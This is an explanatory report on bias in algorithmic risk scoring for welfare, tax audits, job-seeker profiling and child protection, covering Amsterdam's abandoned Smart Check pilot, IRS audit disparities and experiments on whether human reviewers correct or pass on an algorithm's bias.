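When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first selection of cases to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find mistakes in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

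Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. It chose a model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Each case was labeled by whether it had been worth investigating, and the city admitted that staff could interpret this differently. The cases were also unusual in that more than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people on welfare.

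The city then chose to equalise the false positive share, meaning the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought put too much weight on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because an agency needs to investigate only the flagged applications. For the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the unflagged applications were correct.

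When a model wrongly flags the same share of all applications in each group, blameless people are more likely to be flagged if their group makes more mistakes. Suppose 60 percent of one group's applications and 47 percent of another's deserve investigation, and the model wrongly flags 14 percent of all applications in each group. Among people whose applications were fine, it flags 35 percent of the first group and 26 percent of the second.

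### The first model and the human baseline

*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, analyses the model's code and results. Lighthouse could not see individual applicants' records, so the city ran Lighthouse's tests and returned the totals. The first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently.

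| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's own measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Yet its flags were somewhat more reliable for non-Dutch applicants. These rates imply that about 60 percent of non-Dutch cases and 47 percent of Dutch cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", so an imperfect model could not have satisfied all four measures at once.

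While developing the model, the city also recorded that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. That pattern does not hold across the Dutch benefits system. At UWV, the national employee insurance agency, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44 percent of those in the fraud files examined for one region but received 74 percent of the fines, according to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

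The contrast between Amsterdam's caseworkers and its first model may be a real example of the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth derived mathematically. If caseworkers sent Dutch people and women to investigators on weaker grounds, a model trained on the results of those investigations would rate those groups as safer.

But the labels could produce the same pattern. If investigators judged the same mistake more harshly in a non-Dutch applicant's file, the model would have copied their bias. Non-Dutch applicants might also have made more mistakes, for instance because they found the forms harder to read. To distinguish these explanations, the city would have needed investigators to check a random sample of applications without knowing who had sent them.

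### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training cases. Among cases that had been worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. It did the opposite for the other cases. It did not try to correct differences by sex or any other characteristic.

In a test on earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, grew. This is unsurprising, since flags were already more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, and flagging fewer of them leaves mainly the strongest cases.

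Parents who cared for their children full-time were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had not checked its model for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

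In 2023 the city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias changed direction again.

| Who selected | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, on earlier applications | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

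In the pilot, the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was barely better than they were at finding those that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports blames the extra flags on a flagging threshold that was too low, a natural result of training a model on cases in which mistakes were far more common than usual.

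In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, now marks the system as out of use. The entry was updated in September 2025 but still lists better judgement than staff and more equal treatment among the system's advantages, although neither appeared in the pilot.

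Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that going back was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own biases. He has a point, but fairness was not the only reason to stop. A new system that investigates more people without finding mistakes more reliably would be hard to justify even if it were as fair as the old one.

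### Why the bias may have reversed in the pilot

Reweighting is an obvious possible cause of the change in results by nationality, because the city had used it to make the model less likely to flag non-Western applicants. But the same reweighted model had produced nearly equal results on earlier applications, and the reweighting was not aimed at differences by sex. It could explain the whole reversal only if something else had also changed.

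The applicants may have changed. The earlier applications dated from April 2021 to March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. Amsterdam's chosen measure is sensitive to such changes because

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

where p is the share of a group's applications that deserve investigation. Suppose the false positive rate is 20 percent for both sexes and p is 30 percent, so the model wrongly flags 14 percent of each. If p then falls to 15 percent among women only, the model wrongly flags 17 percent of them, or 21 percent more than men, although it treats blameless women and men exactly as before. That is close to the gap in the pilot, but it takes a big change in women's applications within about a year. A smaller change could explain only part of the gap.

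Chance may also account for some of the finding that women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 percent, it would arise by chance about one time in 30.

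The results also depend on who judged the flags. In the earlier test, experts reviewed flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. In the pilot, enforcement staff investigated live claims. If these staff were more willing to confirm a suspicion about a man or a non-Dutch person, they would have recorded fewer false positives for those groups. The same tendency would make it look as if caseworkers wrongly flagged more women and Dutch people, which could explain why the pilot resembled the human baseline. Nobody can check this from the totals the city released, because people decided which flags were wrong in both the pilot and the baseline.

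The pilot also lacked a proper comparison. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the old selection process, while the Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model. The register describes something in between, with enforcement staff first checking every flag and income support staff still able to refer applications that the model had not flagged. A fair comparison needs caseworkers to choose from the same applications without seeing the model's choices, and none of the three accounts describes this.

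The records have flaws. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate the original split between training and test cases, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the published ones. The differences did not change the main findings, but they make it harder to explain a reversal that may have several small causes.

### US tax credit audits and the choice of target

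The Earned Income Tax Credit pays money to Americans on low and moderate incomes, and has replaced welfare as the country's largest cash safety net. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks claims by auditing tax returns, mostly by post, and often freezes the claimant's refund during the audit. Software selects most of the returns to be audited, and race is not among its inputs.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They used 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. Since the IRS doesn't record race, they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from name and neighbourhood.

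The range comes from two ways of using those probabilities. The first counts a taxpayer with a 70 percent probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups, which understates the gap. The second measures how steeply the audit rate rises with the probability of being Black. It overstates the gap under certain conditions, which the team checked against people's self-reported race in North Carolina. The true figure should lie between the two.

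Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants of any race more often, but this explains less than half of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers in the team's main calculation. Among claimants, the IRS audited about 3.0 percent of Black taxpayers and 1.0 percent of others. The gap was widest among unmarried men with dependants.

To find the cause, the team used results from nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Because the IRS had not chosen these people on suspicion, the results avoid the problem of selective labels. The team then simulated different ways of choosing which claimants to audit, keeping the overall audit rate the same.

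| How the IRS chooses credit claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Its real choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total of underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A model built to detect overclaimed credits came close to reproducing the real gap, while one built to detect all underreported tax reversed it. The IRS keeps the details of its selection confidential, but official documents describe its main programme for these audits as a search for ineligible credit claims. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that this choice of target is an important cause of the disparity.

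The target matters because the groups tend to make different mistakes. Auditors removed a child or other dependant from about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of others'. The team suggests that family circumstances and the rules contribute to this gap, since someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim that child. However, the largest sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

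Prediction also widened whatever gap the target created. With perfect knowledge of overclaims, the IRS would audit Black claimants at 1.9 times the rate of others, but with predictions the ratio is 2.6. If the target is total underreported tax, the IRS would audit Black claimants less than others, and prediction widens that gap from 2.2 to 3.8 times. A cut-off enlarges a small difference in scores in a similar way. Gaps in the records may contribute to the disparity in credit audits. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), from the Treasury's inspector general for tax, notes that the data used to verify dependants lacks Social Security numbers more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

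Changing the target would make audits more expensive. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The share of such audits would rise from 3 to 93 percent, raising the average cost per audit from $33 to about $345. Underreporting on the average selected return would rise from about $5,950 to $10,160, so the extra money found would far exceed the extra cost. That comparison is somewhat optimistic, because the research audits examined returns almost line by line and the IRS doesn't collect everything that auditors find. The change would also require enough experienced auditors, and Congress cut the IRS's annual funding from $12.3 billion to $11.2 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to the Tax Policy Center (2026).

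The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. The following year it started 53 percent fewer audits of the credit, introduced a new scoring model and began work on two others, one of them focused on business expenses. Fewer audits harm fewer people, but they do not by themselves narrow the relative gap. If the IRS halved both groups' audit rates, Black claimants would still be audited at nearly three times the rate of other claimants. In May 2025 TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity, and the IRS agreed to monitor it every year.

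### Austria's job-seekers

In Amsterdam and the United States, a flag is bad news for the claimant. Austria's public employment service planned to use a model to decide who should get help. The system, known as AMAS, predicted each job-seeker's chance of finding work and created three groups:

- Group A had a better than 66 percent chance of finding work soon, and would get less support.
- Group C had a less than 25 percent chance of finding work in the longer term, and would go to outside providers.
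- Group B was everyone else, and would have priority for the service's own training and other support.

A version of the formula published after the service tested AMAS in 2018 lowered the scores of women and of citizens of countries outside the European Union. Critics said the system carried past discrimination in the labour market into decisions about support.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested the model on records of young job-seekers in Vienna. It misclassified more than 30 percent of them, which the team considers too many for practical use. The model was also biased by sex, in the opposite direction to the one its formula suggests. It tended to wrongly place women in the group with good prospects, so women who needed support were more likely to miss out.

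The model can overestimate women's chances of finding work even with a negative weight for women, because the weight only lowers a woman's score compared with a man who has the same record. Removing the weight would have raised women's scores and probably made this error worse.

Most of the corrections the team tried made the results more equal at various thresholds, with a modest loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but the test covered young people in one city, and the published formula only approximated the procedure the service used. A 30 percent error rate also doesn't show that caseworkers would have done better with the same people.

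Sam Desiere and Ludo Struyven found a similar trade-off in Belgium. A Flemish model predicted long-term unemployment more accurately than a simple rule, but its mistakes were more unequal. It more often wrongly rated older people, disabled people and people of non-Belgian origin as high-risk. Such a mistake wastes money if the office responds with extra help, but it harms the person's chances if staff give up on them.

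Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in 2020, arguing that the employment service had no legal basis for this kind of profiling. The service won its appeal, and the authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court. The dispute was not about whether the model's predictions were fair.

### Auditing student grants without demographic data

Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch education agency used an algorithm to give students risk scores. An outside auditor would normally compare those scores across ethnic groups, but privacy law can prevent both the agency and the auditor from having data on students' ethnicity. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried another approach with the records of more than 250,000 students.

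An unsupervised tool searches for patterns without anyone specifying which groups to compare. In an invented example, it might find that students on vocational courses who live close to their parents have much higher risk scores than the rest. The results wouldn't show why, or what background those students have. A person would then have to check which groups are overrepresented among those students and whether the higher scores are justified.

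The tool highlighted a disparity between students with a non-European migration background and other students. This disparity was already known, so the audit tested whether the tool could detect it. But finding one known disparity does not show how many unknown ones the tool would miss. It would miss bias against a group whose members are spread evenly across all the recorded characteristics, and it could also highlight clusters that differ for good reasons. An agency would learn more by linking its records to ethnicity data for a one-off check, if the law allows it.

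### Rotterdam, childcare benefits and Britain

Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports found in 2023 that the model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, among others. The city told the newsroom that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city has since suspended the model. Rotterdam's audit office strongly criticised the city's algorithms in 2021, but its second report was much milder, according to Gemeente.nu, a Dutch news site for local government.

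In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people who might be committing childcare benefits fraud. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The Dutch benefits office still uses an algorithm for childcare benefit, but since 2022 it has used it to find parents who may have to repay a large sum, so that staff can offer them personal guidance. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of whom the office had found through the algorithm. The Netherlands Court of Audit warned in 2025 that the office's abuse investigators could read the notes from these conversations. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December that the office was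 still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the public register.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to choose whom to check for fraud among people requesting advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The department tested the model in February 2024 and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. At that point it had not tested for differences by race or sex. As with most such tests, there was no published comparison between the people the model selected and those staff would have selected.

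In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments, and for agencies to stop using it immediately. One of its reasons is a lack of evidence that such systems work, van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*. Amsterdam's pilot supports that criticism. The tax credit research gives less support to a general ban, because an algorithm with a different target would have found more unpaid tax and reversed the racial gap.

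### What claimants think

Benefit recipients are more sceptical of these systems than other people. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for a human official's decision and getting a faster one from an AI that was 5 to 30 percent more likely to wrongly reject a claim. Many people accepted a small loss of accuracy for speed, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant.

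People who were not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A government that consults the general public could therefore believe that claimants support a system they don't want. Offering an appeal to a human official increased trust only slightly. Many British participants preferred a human caseworker even if the AI was equally fast and accurate, so better performance alone may not persuade them.

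The surveys asked about hypothetical decisions to award or refuse benefits, not about choosing people for investigation. They also assigned the AI a higher risk of wrongful rejection, and did not ask people to choose between a biased official and a less biased model. Amsterdam came closer to posing that choice in practice. Its Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and advocates, discussed Smart Check with the city in 2021 and 2022. The council persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but still wanted the experiment to end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

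Evidence of bias among caseworkers did not change the mind of Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member. She said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address rising living costs, the requirement that claimants document every change in their lives, and officials' distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

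## Does human review catch an algorithm's bias?

Agencies that screen people with an algorithm often leave the final decision to an official, and expect the official to catch the system's mistakes. Reviewers sometimes correct a biased system, most clearly in child protection, where they have information the system lacks. In hiring experiments, reviewers largely passed on the system's bias, and some judges have added bias of their own.

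### Two ways for review to fail

Automation bias means following a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. An official with this habit accepts a biased score without correcting it. Selective adherence means following the advice mainly when it fits one's stereotypes, which can produce biased decisions even when the score is neutral.

Suppose a benefits office's model flags 100 claims from the majority group and 100 from a minority group. In each group, 60 of the flagged claims contain an overpayment and 40 are correct. Officials can clear a flagged claim before anyone investigates it.

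| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged by the model | 100 | 100 |
| Flags cleared by officials | 30 | 10 |
| Correct claims among those cleared | 24 | 8 |
| Claims investigated | 70 | 90 |
| Correct claims investigated | 16 | 32 |

The model treated the groups alike, but twice as many blameless people from the minority as from the majority face an investigation because of the flags officials left in place. A supervisor who checked only the overrides would miss this bias, because officials were right about 80 percent of the claims they cleared in each group.

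### Do people follow the advice?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both effects in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. However, people who trusted both too much would have produced the same result. The second experiment, with 904 participants, also found no automation bias, but it did find selective adherence. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

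The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect, so the evidence for selective adherence in these experiments doesn't come from officials. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to the scandal.

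Dutch police officers did show a related tendency in *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). They used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. An officer's intuition need not be a stereotype, and it may be right. But if officers accept only advice they already agree with, a fair system can't correct them when they are wrong.

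### Résumé screening with a biased adviser

Advice had a much larger effect in the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*. Their results cover 528 members of an American online panel, who screened résumés for 16 occupations. Each round worked like this:

1. The participant saw five male candidates. Two were white, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified.
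2. In all rounds but the first, each résumé came with a simulated AI recommendation.
3. The participant had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview.

Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The team measured how often the white candidates were the two. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the results were:

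| AI advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The moderate levels of bias favoring white candidates came from tests of real language models, and participants reproduced them almost exactly. The much-quoted finding that people follow biased AI up to 90 percent of the time applies only to severe bias in high-status jobs. It also doesn't directly measure applicants' chances of an interview. If reviewers shortlist three people from a pool of two white and two other candidates, and 90 percent of shortlists include both white candidates while the rest include only one, each white candidate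 has a 95 percent chance of an interview and each of the others has a 55 percent chance. The impact ratio is then 0.58, well below the four-fifths threshold.

Participants followed the advice whether it fitted racial stereotypes or contradicted them, so selective adherence does not explain the result. It isn't quite automation bias either, because nothing in the résumés contradicted the advice. With four equally good candidates and three places, the recommendation was a convenient tie-breaker. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants had evidence against the prediction, which may be why they deferred less. Many real shortlists contain close calls, but this experiment can't show whether people would follow an AI that recommended a clearly weaker candidate.

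Distrusting the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. Among those who rated its advice as poor, severe bias against white candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the chance of a mostly white shortlist by about 45 percentage points. Neither hiring experience nor Implicit Association Test scores helped predict who would follow the AI.

### Recruiters and bankers with something at stake

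The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking to choose between pairs of these participants as applicants. The better the chosen applicant had done, the more the professional earned.

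Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from one of two AIs. The "fair" AI did not use sex or nationality, while the "generic" AI used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The team told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed its advice as readily as others followed the fair AI's.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. The fair AI removed this preference but did not remove bias by nationality. With the generic AI, the professionals favoured men, so their review did not stop its discrimination. They often went against the AI's grades, choosing even an applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55 percent of the time. But small shifts across many choices were enough to change which sex had the advantage.

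The professionals had also stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. But the same pattern would also appear if the AI's influence and the person's own preference added together, without anyone trusting the advice selectively.

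Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. Their overrides might compare better in practice, because the team trained the models on the same applicants the professionals then judged, and models usually perform worse on people outside their training data.

### Child protection in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores children's risk when somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect. Call workers see the score and decide whether to send an investigator. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that workers narrowed the racial gap that the score alone would have produced. After the county supplied better data, the team repeated its calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton,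 Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

GroupLens' summary of the research (2022) describes a case in which a worker checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a ten-year-old prison term irrelevant. A score built on past records can't easily separate relevant records from irrelevant ones.

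The last row assumes that the county would have investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk, 58 percent of the total. The gap could be larger partly because more families would be investigated, but the ratio between the groups is also larger (1.36, against 1.16 for workers with the tool). The workers' gap hardly changed after they began using the tool. They kept most of the score's disparity out of their decisions, but these figures don't show that reviewing scores made them much fairer than before.

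A smaller gap is also not necessarily more accurate, since the children may have faced different levels of danger. The original analysis found the score alone 4.5 points more accurate than the workers. With the better data, the score was 2 points less accurate than the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

Two other studies of the county are more favourable to combining workers with the tool. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied what happened when a software fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. This is good evidence against automation bias, because the errors were real and the workers were doing their ordinary jobs.

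*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) compared how decisions changed for Black and white children when the tool was introduced. It found that the tool reduced disparities in who was investigated and in later decisions about the family. Since the raw gap fell by less than a point, the size of any reduction depends on how researchers account for changes in the families reported. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the tool.

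### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a trial involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For roughly half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history but did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard.

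Teams with the score investigated as many families as before, but chose them better. Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, by a statistically significant amount.

Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at that risk level, but with it, the rates were similar. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the true effect could be much smaller. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

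The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score saved them from piecing together a family's past, so they could pay more attention to what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, where psychologists would expect bias to be worst. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also made better decisions than the score alone would have produced, partly because they avoided investigating Hispanic and low-income children disproportionately. They had to calculate this rather than test it because the county could not legally base decisions on the score alone.

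The Colorado workers had several advantages over the résumé screeners. They had important information that the algorithm lacked, knew what it left out, and had to reach a unanimous decision with colleagues. They could discuss the score as one more fact about the case rather than having to approve a recommendation.

### Judges with risk scores

Judges also know things that an algorithm doesn't, but they may not use that knowledge fairly. Kentucky law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and judges could override the recommendation. In a 2019 study cited by Grimon and Mills, Alex Albright found that they did so more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate score. The benefits example above shows the same pattern.

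Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10 percent improved on it in both accuracy and fairness. Managers who overruled job tests also made worse hires on average. An agency that banned overrides would lose the improvements some reviewers make, but it has no reason to assume that the typical override is an improvement.

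Overrides can also favour a group. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges were lenient with young defendants whom a sentencing tool rated high-risk. Youth predicts reoffending, but many people think it also makes a person less to blame. The judges may have been pursuing an aim that the tool ignored, but their leniency would count as a mistake in an accuracy test.

### What European law requires

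The EU's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk, along with systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), suppliers of high-risk systems must document how they manage risks, govern their data, make the system transparent and provide for human oversight throughout its life.

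Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. The agency that uses it must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A public body must also assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first use. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not selective adherence, which can make decisions unfair even when the system has passed every test for fairness.

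The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring and benefits. Agencies should check the Act's current text before planning around either date.

The evidence does not support relying on human oversight as the main safeguard. The Commission's own researchers reached this conclusion, reporting that "human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination" (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The Act does not rely on oversight alone, because its duties on data and risk apply whether or not an official reviews each case. Under Kupor's guidance for US federal hiring, by contrast, an official's independent review generally exempts a tool from the required testing.

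### What helps reviewers

An official can reach a judgement before seeing the score. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing its advice. Participants chose healthier ingredients for meals, so the effect may differ in a personnel office. Deciding first doesn't reduce the official's own bias, but it records what the official would have done without the score. An agency that can't do this for every file could do it for a random sample.

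Written reasons are useful if the agency says in advance which ones it will accept. The professionals in the European experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override. One workable rule would allow an override only for a relevant fact the system lacked, such as the new allegation in Colorado or a document that arrived late. This would rule out reasons such as "not a good fit", and another official could check whether the fact was true.

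The agency also has to count overrides by group and in both directions. In the benefits example, the warning sign was that officials cleared 30 percent of flags in one group and 10 percent in the other. To find out whether the difference was justified, the office would need to investigate a random sample of both cleared and uncleared claims. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias at the Danish recruitment agency Jobindex, separates the stages similarly, comparing the AI's list of candidates with the recruiters' selection from that list, and then with the candidates recruiters add through their own searches. Recruiters choose whether to look at the list, so differences between jobs with and without AI could partly reflect which jobs they use it for.

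There is less evidence that bias awareness exercises help. Taking an Implicit Association Test before screening made Wilson's participants about 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test did not measurably change how closely participants followed the AI.

An agency can test for automation bias by deliberately repeating the Allegheny fault in a training exercise, where it can't harm any applicant or claimant. The agency would give officials closed files with known outcomes and attach wrong scores to some of them. If officials accept the wrong scores as often as the right ones, the agency should test and monitor the system as if it made the decisions by itself.
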